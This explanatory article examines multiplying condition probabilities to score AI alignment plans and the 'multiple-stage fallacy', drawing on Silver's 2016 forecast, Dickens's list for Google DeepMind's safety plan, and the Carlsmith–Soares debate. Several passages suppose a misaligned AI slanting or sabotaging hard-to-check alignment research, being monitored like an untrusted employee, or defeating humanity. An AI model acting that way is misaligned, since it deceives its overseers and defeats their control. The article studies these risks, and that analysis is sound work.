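# Multiplying Assumption Probabilities to Judge AI Alignment Plans, and the Multiple-Stage Fallacy

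## Multiplying probabilities to score a plan, and the objection to it

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers, or humanity as a whole, intend. An alignment plan is a proposed way to do this with advanced systems, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Most of these systems do not exist yet, so nobody can look up how often similar plans have worked. People can still list the conditions that would have to hold for a plan to work as written, and estimate the probability of each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the plan's product score.

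The alternative to multiplying probabilities is to estimate a single probability for the whole outcome directly. Two researchers whose direct estimates are 10% and 60% have little to discuss beyond the numbers. If they split the plan into the same five conditions, they may find that they agree about four of them, and they can then argue about the fifth or design an experiment that bears on it. Critics object that a long list of conditions tends to push the product far below any sensible estimate. They call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

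### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on a theorem of probability, the chain rule. For three conditions A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B in a world where A holds. P(B) is an unconditional probability, which assumes nothing about A. Tsun's *Independence*, a chapter of University of Washington course notes, illustrates the rule with a shuffled deck. The chance that the top three cards are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order, is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50. The denominators shrink because each card drawn leaves one fewer in the deck, which changes the odds for the next.

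The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which says that P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two conditions. The rule for three comes from treating "A and B" as a single event, applying the two-condition rule to it and C, and then applying the rule again to A and B. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the same steps as a tree. Each condition is a fork, and each branch has a probability conditional on the earlier branches. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

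The order of the conditions doesn't affect the true product, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. An estimator can therefore use whichever order makes the probabilities easiest to judge, which is usually the order in which the events would occur.

Many people instead multiply unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C). This is correct only when the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them hold doesn't change the probabilities of the others. In another of Tsun's examples, one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 90%, and someone picks one at random and tosses it three times. Before any toss, each toss has a 0.6 chance of heads, so multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The real chance of three heads is the average of 0.3³ and 0.9³, which is 0.378. The chain rule gives the same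 answer, with factors of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.84, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is the 90% one.

The shortcut's answer is too low here, but it can also be too high. In *Conditional Probability*, notes for Berkeley's EECS 70 course, two cards are drawn from a deck, and each has a 1/13 chance of being an ace. The shortcut therefore puts the chance of two aces at 1/169. But once the first ace is drawn, only 3 of the remaining 51 cards are aces, so the actual chance is 1/221. The shortcut can thus be wrong in either direction when conditions are dependent, meaning that learning that one holds changes the probability of another.

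Independence among several conditions also requires more than independence between each pair. Under the definition in both sets of notes, the probabilities must multiply for every subset of two or more conditions, which makes 26 equations for five conditions. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin twice, then "the first toss is heads", "the second toss is heads" and "the two tosses match" are independent in every pair, but if any two of them are true, the third must be true as well.

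### A plan with five conditions

Suppose developers intend to have early AI systems do alignment research to find a method for aligning the stronger systems that come later. The early systems would be good enough to make real progress but weak enough for people to supervise. For this plan to work as written, five conditions must hold.

The early systems must work honestly, without slanting or sabotaging their results, and people must be able to catch the mistakes they will still make. The research must finish before stronger systems arrive. The resulting method must work on those stronger systems, although the early systems could test it only on weaker ones. And developers must adopt it, however much money or time it takes.

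Give each condition a probability of 0.8 and assume for now that all five are independent.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The early systems work honestly | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| People can catch the systems' mistakes | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| There is time before stronger systems arrive | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| The method still works on stronger systems | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Developers adopt the method | 0.8 | 0.33 |

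The product score is 0.33. An estimator who thinks each condition is likely must therefore conclude that the plan will probably fail, which surprises many people when they first do the calculation. The score depends heavily on the number of conditions. Ten conditions at 0.8 each give 0.11, and twenty give about 0.01.

The 0.33 is the probability that all five conditions hold, so the remaining 0.67 is the probability that at least one fails, not the probability of a disaster. Multiplying is valid if the conditions are independent, or if each 0.8 already assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold. The table would look the same in either case, so a reader cannot tell from the numbers whether the person who wrote them considered dependence.

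### Six stages of doom

The best-known example used against the method comes from an American election. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which put Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Trump had to survive all six, and Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each. As the statistician Peter Bruce wrote in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, 0.5 to the sixth power is 0.0156, a little under 2%.

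Trump's nomination does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. A better test is to compare Silver's estimates with prediction markets partway through the race. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's estimates for the remaining two gave him at most a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of winning the nomination. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied about 75%.

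That price moved a good deal, so the size of the gap depends on the day and the market. HuffPost, citing PredictWise's market-based forecasts, had Trump at about 81% at the end of February and in the 70s through most of March, before a sharp fall. On the PredictIt market, his price dropped from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April, as Athavaley (2016) reported for Reuters in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. Even the lowest of these prices is well above 25%, the maximum implied by Silver's numbers.

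Correcting only the last two stages still leaves the forecast low. Silver gave each of the first four stages a probability of one half, which multiply to 1/16. Replacing his combined 1/4 for the last two stages with the market's 75% gives 4.7%, a little over twice the published 2%. If 2% was a serious error, a good part of it came from the early stages, where no market price exists to check each probability separately.

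Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, tested Silver's number differently. Seventeen candidates entered the race, and each had to get through the same six stages, which included gaining attention, withstanding scrutiny, doing well in the early states and collecting delegates. If every candidate had an even chance at each stage, each would have had under a 2% chance of winning, and all seventeen together about 27%. The total should have been close to 100%, because somebody had to win. The Bar-Yams argue that Trump's rivals did not deserve better odds than he did, because he was leading the polls at the time and the others, if anything, had the harder path. An average candidate in a field of seventeen has a 5.9% chance, or about 0.62 at each of six stages. The Bar-Yams' main complaint was that Silver treated the stages as independent, although success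 at one makes success at the next more likely.

Silver explained the error differently. In May 2016 he wrote that the forecast was a mistake and more than bad luck. Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes his explanation that the early figures came from no statistical model and were "subjective odds", or educated guesses, and that he and his staff had been slow to change their minds as evidence came in. Morris's *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016) reports that he still put Trump's chances at only 12 or 13% in early January. Silver said he had no model because there was too little history, as the present nomination process dates only from 1972. He also judged the early forecasts overconfident, though Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports his caveat that it is hard to judge the accuracy of a probability from a single event.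 Ten years later, in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver called the episode "the biggest mistake of my career" and blamed his attachment to a tidy story in which populist candidates surge in the polls and then collapse.

Silver later thought that 10 to 12% would have been a reasonable starting point. Wang (2016) discussed the revision in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and a reader of the blog explained where the range came from. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom lost, and had started from the assumption that every success rate was equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance that the next such candidate wins after n straight losses is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% for six losses and 10% for eight. This direct estimate has no stages and is six to eight times as high as the product of the six halves. Wang,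 a forecaster who had relied on polls alone and had done better, thought the new number was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay respectable, and doubted that Silver would have revised anything had Trump lost.

That suspicion is fair, but the comparison is useful whatever Silver's motives were. Six stages at 0.7 each multiply to 12%, and six at 0.5 to under 2%. Few people could defend choosing 0.5 over 0.7 for a stage like "survives heightened scrutiny", yet making that choice at all six stages changes the answer more than sevenfold.

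### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the error the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post in early 2016, during the primaries. As he describes it, someone lists several stages on the way to an outcome, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. People can do this for nearly any outcome, including ones that later happened. Yudkowsky had earlier called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone, and people who have learned to avoid it tend to accept a low probability for anything with a long list of requirements.

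He named three faults behind it. People multiply unconditional probabilities, when each later probability should be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. They give numbers nearer to 50% than the evidence supports, so a long enough list of stages drives the product toward zero for any outcome. And they neglect ways the outcome can come about even if a listed condition is false.

He also warned that knowing the probabilities should be conditional does not correct the first fault, because people find it hard to change their minds enough in response to an imagined surprise. In 2015, Silver could suppose that Trump had survived four stages, but supposing it moved his estimate much less than seeing it would have. His second warning was that a person who wants a low probability will be tempted to add stages.

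Silver's forecast illustrates some of these points better than others. To match the market in March, the last two stages needed probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.8, and Yudkowsky remarked that these would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had not seen the market price. The forecast is a weaker example of alternative routes, and his original post said they did not seem critical in Silver's case. The later Arbital entry still uses the race as an example of them, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, which made the "Endgame" stage unnecessary. Dropping that stage raises Silver's estimate only from 1.6% to 3.1%. Conditional probability explains the example equally well, since a candidate who arrives at the convention with a majority of delegates is nearly certain to win there.

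Jeff Kaufman objected to the post almost at once. Yudkowsky had linked to Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work, and had called it an extreme example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that every probability in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier failures not having happened, that he had left out alternative routes because one seemed far more likely than the others, and that he would have been glad to find cryonics promising. He wanted to see more cases, and whether the approach had been useful in them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

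One commenter objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves it unclear whether the fallacy is splitting an outcome into stages at all or making particular mistakes while doing so. Splitting is valid in principle because, by the chain rule, correct conditional probabilities always multiply to the correct answer. Yudkowsky also advises never using the method. That advice rests on a claim that people estimate these probabilities poorly, and a single election forecast is weak evidence for it.

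## Listing what a plan depends on

Few alignment plans list the conditions they depend on, so somebody has to read the plan and write the list. Two careful readers can write different lists, so the product score depends on what each reader includes and how they phrase it, as well as on the probabilities they assign.

Google DeepMind published one of the more detailed plans in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company would first train a model to pursue the intended goals and then, in case the training fails, monitor and restrict it as a security team would an untrusted employee.

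In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety on his own website, turned this plan into a list. He thought the plan was the best that any leading AI company had published. He drafted the essay soon after the plan came out and posted it in June 2026, noting that he was unsure what the companies' plans looked like by then.

### Eight conditions for Google's plan

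Dickens sorts his conditions by the part of the plan that creates them. The first two in the table come from Google's decision to postpone working out how to handle much stronger systems until it understands them better. The next two come from its plan to tighten safeguards once systems become capable enough to be dangerous. The last four come from bootstrapping, the use of AI systems to align their successors.

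| Dickens's condition | Basis in Google's plan |
|---|---|
| Capabilities grow at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps | A core assumption, in somewhat different terms |
| Once stronger capabilities emerge, there is enough time to find mitigations | An expectation, provided that safety research speeds up too |
| Google or somebody else can accurately determine which capability level is dangerous | An aim, with difficulties that Google admits |
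| Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if they exist | An aim, provided that testers try hard enough |
| The AI used for bootstrapping is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned | Only the first alternative |
| Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research | Dickens's inference |
| An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not an existential threat | Dickens's inference |
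| A strong AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment | Dickens's inference |

Dickens finds some of the eight assumptions likely and others questionable, and says the whole plan fails if any one of them fails. He adds that the plan depends on many more, which he left out for brevity. If each of the eight had a probability of 0.8, the product would be 0.17.

Google's wording of the first condition differs from Dickens's in a way that affects the probability it should get. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development (computing power, data and research effort). Their approach can cope with sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They don't assume smooth progress over calendar time, because they think AI systems could plausibly take over much of AI research and speed it up drastically.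 Five years of progress could arrive in six months without violating Google's assumption, although few people would call that pace predictable. An estimator who works from Dickens's phrasing will probably give the condition too low a probability, and may then count the same worry again under "enough time".

Shah and colleagues expect to foresee new risks early enough as long as safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research. They think it will at first, since both kinds of research involve tasks that AI can speed up, such as running experiments and building datasets. They don't claim to know whether this will last.

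The conditions about danger levels and tests come from Google's work on misuse, where a person wants to do harm with the system. Shah and colleagues think it is feasible to set danger thresholds for current and near-future models, but hard for models far beyond them. They also do not know how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's full abilities. In one case they cite, techniques such as tool use and step-by-step reasoning raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, so a tester who had not tried them would have badly underestimated the system.

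By Google's account, the bootstrapping condition is harder to meet than Dickens's list suggests. Dickens gives bootstrapping three ways to succeed, but Shah and colleagues write that only their first line of defense, training an aligned model, makes it possible. An aligned model will try its best to align the next one. A closely guarded misaligned model could still sabotage research that people find hard to check, and guarding it does not make it try to align the next model.

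The remaining three are Dickens's inferences, although the plan comes close to stating one of them. Shah and colleagues say that Google may need to invest more in AI-assisted safety research if automation turns out to favor capabilities. Dickens asks whether a company would do this when it could spend the computing power on something more profitable, which a written plan can't settle. He also doubts whether a merely strong AI could solve alignment, briefly suggesting that people may need to make moral progress before they know how AI ought to behave, and that an unaligned AI may be unable to help with that.

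### Deciding what belongs on the list

Planners outside AI have had this problem for a long time. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar describes a method that he and others developed for military plans and later used on companies and universities. A condition is "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if future events could overturn it. Dewar's example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The guest's availability is load-bearing, and it's vulnerable if this is a first date but fairly safe if it's a spouse's birthday. The planner may also assume, without ever noticing, that the guest likes seafood. To find such hidden assumptions, Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of.

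Dewar's planners look for surprises and don't multiply probabilities, so they can safely ignore the hundreds of trivial conditions any plan depends on, such as the sun rising tomorrow. An estimator can usually ignore them too, because a factor of 0.999 changes almost nothing, but a hundred factors of 0.99 multiply to 0.37.

In an earlier version of the method, an assumption was important if its negation would significantly change the plan, according to an essay on The Lateral Lens also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. Multiplying probabilities requires a stricter test, because it treats every assumption as indispensable. An assumption belongs on the list only if the plan would fail were it false.

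This stricter test removes most of the five core assumptions that Shah and colleagues list for their own plan. They assume that AI will not stop improving at human level, that the arrival date of powerful systems is uncertain, and that AI-run research may accelerate progress. If any of these were false, the job would mostly get easier or stay the same. They are reasons for having the plan, so their probabilities don't belong in the product.

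The assumption of continuous progress passes the test. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts that Google should plan mostly for continuous progress, but he also wants some plan for a sudden jump. He says Google's current plan for a jump amounts to pushing a big red alarm button.

The plan depends on only part of the fifth core assumption, that developers will keep building AI by current methods. Shah and colleagues consider two ways it could be false. If progress stalled, the plan would "fail relatively gracefully", since the dangers it addresses would shrink too. If a new approach displaced the current one, many of their proposals would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink the whole plan. The list should therefore say "no new approach displaces the current one", which is easier to satisfy than "current methods keep improving".

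Dickens omits this condition and two others that Shah and colleagues mention in connection with misuse. First, other leading developers must adopt comparable safeguards, since otherwise a bad actor can use a less secure system. Second, dangerous capabilities must arise in models from a few central developers, because Google can't block access to something that people can rebuild from easily copied parts. His list therefore leaves out some conditions, and elsewhere it requires too much.

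One example is the word "accurately" in the condition about danger levels. Developers commonly leave a safety buffer, so that their tests raise an alarm well before a model reaches the threshold. Setting the threshold too high defeats the plan, but setting it too low only wastes effort. The plan therefore requires only that the threshold not be too high, and any further accuracy is helpful but not necessary. Dickens draws this distinction in a flowchart later in the essay, which uses different shapes for conditions that an outcome requires and conditions that only help, but he doesn't apply it to the eight conditions.

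The condition that a strong AI can "solve alignment" is also stricter than bootstrapping requires. In bootstrapping, each system only has to align the next one, so no single system has to solve the entire problem. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* described such a chain, in which each step's chance of success depends on how much stronger the successor is and how much time is available for the work.

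Some entries overlap. For example, an aligned bootstrapping system is unlikely to be an existential threat unless somebody steals or misuses it. An estimator who gives 0.7 to "it is aligned" and another 0.7 to "it is not a threat" gets 0.49, which counts much of the same risk twice. If an aligned system has a 0.95 chance of being no threat, the probability that both hold is about 0.67. The estimator can merge the two entries, or keep both and estimate the second probability assuming the system is aligned.

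An entry that contains an "or" needs its own calculation. Suppose the bootstrapping system has a 0.6 chance of being aligned. If it isn't, there is a 0.3 chance that people easily spot the misalignment, and if they don't, a 0.2 chance that the misalignment doesn't matter. The condition fails only if all three alternatives fail, so its probability of failing is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.22, and its probability of holding is about 0.78. Someone who overlooks the "or" will enter 0.6, which would be correct if, as Google holds, the system must be aligned. Dickens calls such entries disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough, and wants plans to contain more of them.

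The biggest correction concerns what the plan is supposed to achieve. Shah and colleagues set a goal for systems around the level of the most skilled people. They would use AI to speed up alignment research, but automating it isn't their primary aim. They discuss bootstrapping mainly in connection with superintelligence, whose particular risks they leave to future research. The plan might therefore achieve their goal without any of the four bootstrapping conditions, though it would depend on them more if progress accelerated sharply. Dickens judges the plan as a path to aligned superintelligence, and all four conditions belong on the list for that outcome. At 0.8 each, four conditions give 0.41 and eight give 0.17. Two people who agree about every condition can get these two scores for the same plan because neither wrote down the outcome first.

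### Listing for success or for failure

Dickens listed what has to go right, but he could also have listed what has to go wrong for the plan to end in disaster. The best-known argument about how such lists should work arose from a list of the second kind.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy that first circulated in 2021, lists six conditions that together would mean an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each condition a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought the true figure was many times higher. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published with Carlsmith's replies, include an objection to the form of the argument.

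Soares starts from Yudkowsky's point about moderate probabilities. If each condition has even odds, six conditions multiply to 1/64 and three to 1/8. Carlsmith had tried a version with three conditions, and also a positive version that argued for survival. Soares replied that the positive version doesn't help. If catastrophe requires every condition to hold, survival requires only that one of them fail, so the positive version is a list of alternatives. At even odds, adding alternatives raises the answer as fast as adding requirements lowers it. The probability of survival is 7/8 with three alternatives and 63/64 with six.

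Engineers call these two versions a fault tree and a success tree. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) treats the second as the logical complement of the first. Every "and" in one tree becomes an "or" in the other, and the probabilities of failure and success add up to 1. Rewriting a list this way can change how it feels to read, but it doesn't change the plan's calculated probability of success.

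Soares wanted a separate list of what survival requires. In his example, humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment must turn out to be pretty easy, and the research culture must be competent and conscious of alignment. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Soares says the numbers aren't his and he uses them only to show what such an argument feels like. If the same numbers were given to three requirements for catastrophe, the probability of survival would be 77.5%.

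He asks estimators to write both lists and reconcile them. Suppose one person gets 5% for catastrophe from the first list and 22.5% for survival from the second. One or the other has to happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they fall 72.5 points short. Perhaps the person's numbers on one list are too low, or the first list omits some ways for a catastrophe to happen, or the second includes things that survival doesn't require. Finding the gap is useful in any of these cases, but the gap alone doesn't show that the catastrophe figure is the wrong one.

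*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives a fuller list of what survival requires, with roughly fifteen entries. For example, there must be some way to use AI that prevents the world's destruction, researchers must notice every lethal problem in time, and the leading team must not split up or leak its technology. If each of fifteen entries had a probability of 0.8, their product would be about 3.5%. Soares anticipated the objection that he was committing the fallacy in reverse. He conceded that the entries are correlated, that a good enough technical solution might make good teamwork or global coordination unnecessary, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product.

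A reader who posts as titotal also noticed that Soares's list has no entry for whether an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity, although the argument relies on this being nearly certain. Calling something a requirement for survival means claiming that its absence is fatal. That claim can have its own conditions, which would appear in a list of what catastrophe requires but not in a list of what survival requires.

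Engineers usually list the ways a system can fail rather than the ways it can succeed, and NASA's handbook gives two reasons. People agree more easily on what counts as failure. A crashed aircraft has clearly failed, but people can argue about whether one that flies slower than hoped is a success. According to the handbook, there are also more ways in practice for a system to succeed than to fail. The first reason applies well to AI, but Soares denies the second, since he thinks most of the possible outcomes are ruin.

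### Avoiding a catastrophe or reaching safety

In *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) made a related complaint. Carlsmith had asked how a catastrophe might come about, but Lifland would have preferred to ask how the world might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He compared this to how players of a strategy board game often think in terms of win conditions, positions from which they would feel fairly confident of winning. As an intermediate state of this kind, he suggested one where the major developers agree to slow down, use weaker aligned systems to stop others from building dangerous ones, and do a great deal of alignment research.

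He accepted that the two questions should in principle give consistent answers. But he thought the first leads people to imagine one dangerous system and ask whether it would take over, so they forget how many organizations might build one. If ten organizations each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A condition such as "somebody releases a dangerous system" may therefore deserve a very high probability, which people hesitate to give because it sounds overconfident.

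Carlsmith replied that asking about an ideal outcome would bring in too much, including the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that what matters is whether the world reaches a state in which nobody releases such systems, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being ideal, so an estimator can ask about stability alone. That seems right, and it removes much of Carlsmith's objection. But an estimator can account for the number of organizations without a list for success, by writing "at least one organization" in Carlsmith's list where an entry might otherwise suggest a single system. Lifland recommended at least using both approaches and reconciling the results.

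### How conjunctive an argument really is

Carlsmith's main answer to Soares was that some outcomes really are conjunctive, meaning that they require several things to all happen. His example was the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It is not a fallacy to split this prediction into its parts and multiply their tiny probabilities. In Carlsmith's view, every argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and whoever lists its assumptions should present it as exactly that conjunctive.

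This rules out general advice such as "use fewer conditions" or "always include alternatives". If a single underlying factor would make several entries come true together, Carlsmith wants estimators to list that factor as its own entry. He thought his own argument had at least two separate parts, that advanced AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and that three was close to the minimum. He rejected the charge that he had padded the list, because reasonable people's uncertainty about when AI arrives and about how hard alignment is can have quite different sources. He wrote his positive version mainly because some people think it virtuous to be skeptical of any claim put to them, and so give every claim a low probability.

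Soares accepted that arguments differ in this way but thought Carlsmith had them the wrong way round, because survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right at once. They therefore disagree about how the principle applies to AI. Carlsmith offers no procedure for settling this disagreement, only what he calls "discriminating taste" in dividing an argument at its natural joints, and people with different views of AI will divide it differently.

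He did find one weakness in the survival list that doesn't take taste to see. The list's result assumes that survival requires all three entries, and nobody should be 100% sure of that. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose that survival is certain if all three entries hold and has a 30% chance if any of them fails. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is about twice the 22.5% that comes from multiplying the three entries.

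The 30% is the disputed number. Soares, who expects ruin by default, would put it much lower, and at 5% the total is only 26%. The same calculation works on Dickens's list, which assumes that Google's plan fails if any entry is false. An estimator can check an entry by supposing it is false and estimating the probability that the plan succeeds anyway. If that probability is well above zero, the entry is not a requirement, and multiplying the probabilities understates the plan's chances.

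## Giving each condition a probability

After listing the conditions, the estimator must assign each one a probability, usually without any record of similar cases. An error in one probability changes the product only a little, but if the probabilities are all too high or all too low, the errors compound when multiplied.

### Shading toward the middle

Yudkowsky complained that people habitually give numbers too near 50%. For any single condition, this looks like ordinary caution. Suppose five conditions each have a true probability of 0.95, and a careful estimator writes 0.85 for each. Hardly anyone would object to one of these numbers, but their product is 0.44 when it should be 0.77. With ten conditions, it is 0.20 when it should be 0.60.

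| Number of conditions | Product at 0.95 each | Product at 0.85 each | Product at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

Each underestimated probability lowers the product by about a tenth, so the estimate is 43% below the true figure after five conditions and 67% below it after ten.

In the extreme case, every condition gets even odds, which gives 1/64 (about 1.5%) for Carlsmith's list of six conditions and 1/8 (12.5%) for his list of three. Soares used both figures to criticize Carlsmith's estimate. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will tend to end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two figures (4.4%), and Soares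 worried that the report's probabilities mostly reflected the method.

Carlsmith got roughly 5% from a list of six conditions and again from a list of three. Pure shading would have made the two answers differ eightfold, so their agreement is evidence against it. The evidence is weak because someone who already knows the answer from one list can easily pick numbers for the other that reproduce it.

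Soares also tried the test on himself. For the three-condition list he had given 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-condition list would give a lower figure, then quickly wrote down his probabilities to the nearest 5%. They were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight points, although he was watching for the effect and had rounded two probabilities up to 100%. He thought the true figure was higher than both estimates. The eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, most of which must come from different beliefs about AI.

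Shading does not always lower the product, because moving estimates toward 50% raises the low ones as well as lowering the high ones. Take a plan with four conditions at 0.95 and a fifth at 0.10, for a true product of 0.08. An estimator who writes 0.85 for the four and 0.25 for the fifth gets 0.13, which makes the plan look more likely to succeed than it is. The complaint that multiplying is too pessimistic therefore applies to lists made up mostly of likely conditions, but not to a plan with one nearly hopeless condition.

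Lists of alternatives have the opposite problem. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slightly overestimating each item on a long list of ways something could happen makes the total very large. If ten independent routes to an outcome each have a 2% chance, there is an 18% chance that at least one occurs. An estimator who feels 2% is too precise and writes 5% for each gets 40%. According to the post, people rarely write out such a calculation and are more likely to say that the case for something "is disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit.

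### Whether people really shade

Studies of human judgment usually find that people are overconfident, which would make the numbers too extreme. If events someone calls 95% likely happen 85% of the time, 0.85 is the right number to enter, and 0.44 is the right product in the example above. Arbital warns that people who have read about overconfidence are the most prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, because they have learned to distrust any 90% estimate. The warning is useful only to someone who knows whether their own probabilities tend to be too extreme or not extreme enough.

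An experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973) suggests that the probability people give depends on how they are asked. It used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being above the true figure. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that each was above the true figure. If the two methods drew out the same beliefs, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1.

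The first group's probabilities were too extreme, since events it put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group's were too moderate, since events it put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. Equivalently, the first group was 90% sure that events would not happen and was right 76% of the time, while the second was 66% sure and was right 74% of the time. If a plan had five independent conditions, all judged with the first group's error, the product would be 0.59 instead of the correct 0.25. With the second group's error, it would be 0.13 instead of 0.22.

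Someone scoring an alignment plan is, like the second group, given a condition and asked for its probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that even odds are a natural starting point for this task and that people don't move far enough from them. That supports Soares's worry, although the error on the overconfident side was larger. Almanac facts are also an imperfect stand-in for the behavior of future AI systems.

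In the 1960s, psychologists noticed another form of excessive moderation. People who saw evidence changed their probabilities in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating on evidence, requires. The review *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1977) calls this conservatism, the field's standard term.

AI forecasters show something similar. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had several models forecast 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. About 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. The researchers describe this as a lean toward "yes", but a pull toward 50% would produce the same pattern.

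### Judging the whole chain at once

An estimator who distrusts the product of the probabilities could judge the whole plan directly. But experiments on chains of events suggest that these direct judgments are also unreliable, and that they make plans look more likely to succeed than they are.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. People also preferred the 50% bet to one that paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet has a 52% chance of winning.

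Tversky and Kahneman explain these choices by anchoring, in which people start from a number already in view and adjust it too little. For a chain, that number is the probability of a single step, so "90% red" pulls the estimate for seven draws upward and "10% red" pulls the estimate for at least one success downward. They showed the same effect in arithmetic by giving high school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

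Some people may not multiply, even roughly. *Evaluation of compound probabilities in sequential choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1982), a reprint of a paper from the early 1970s, cites experiments in which many people seemed to add the chances at successive stages.

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed volunteers at the University of Oregon twelve sets of three game spinners, each partly black, and asked them to estimate the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The true chances were 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%. Even a badly wrong estimate can respect the rule that three things can't all happen more often than the least likely of them does, but only 22% of the volunteers kept to that rule on all twelve sets.

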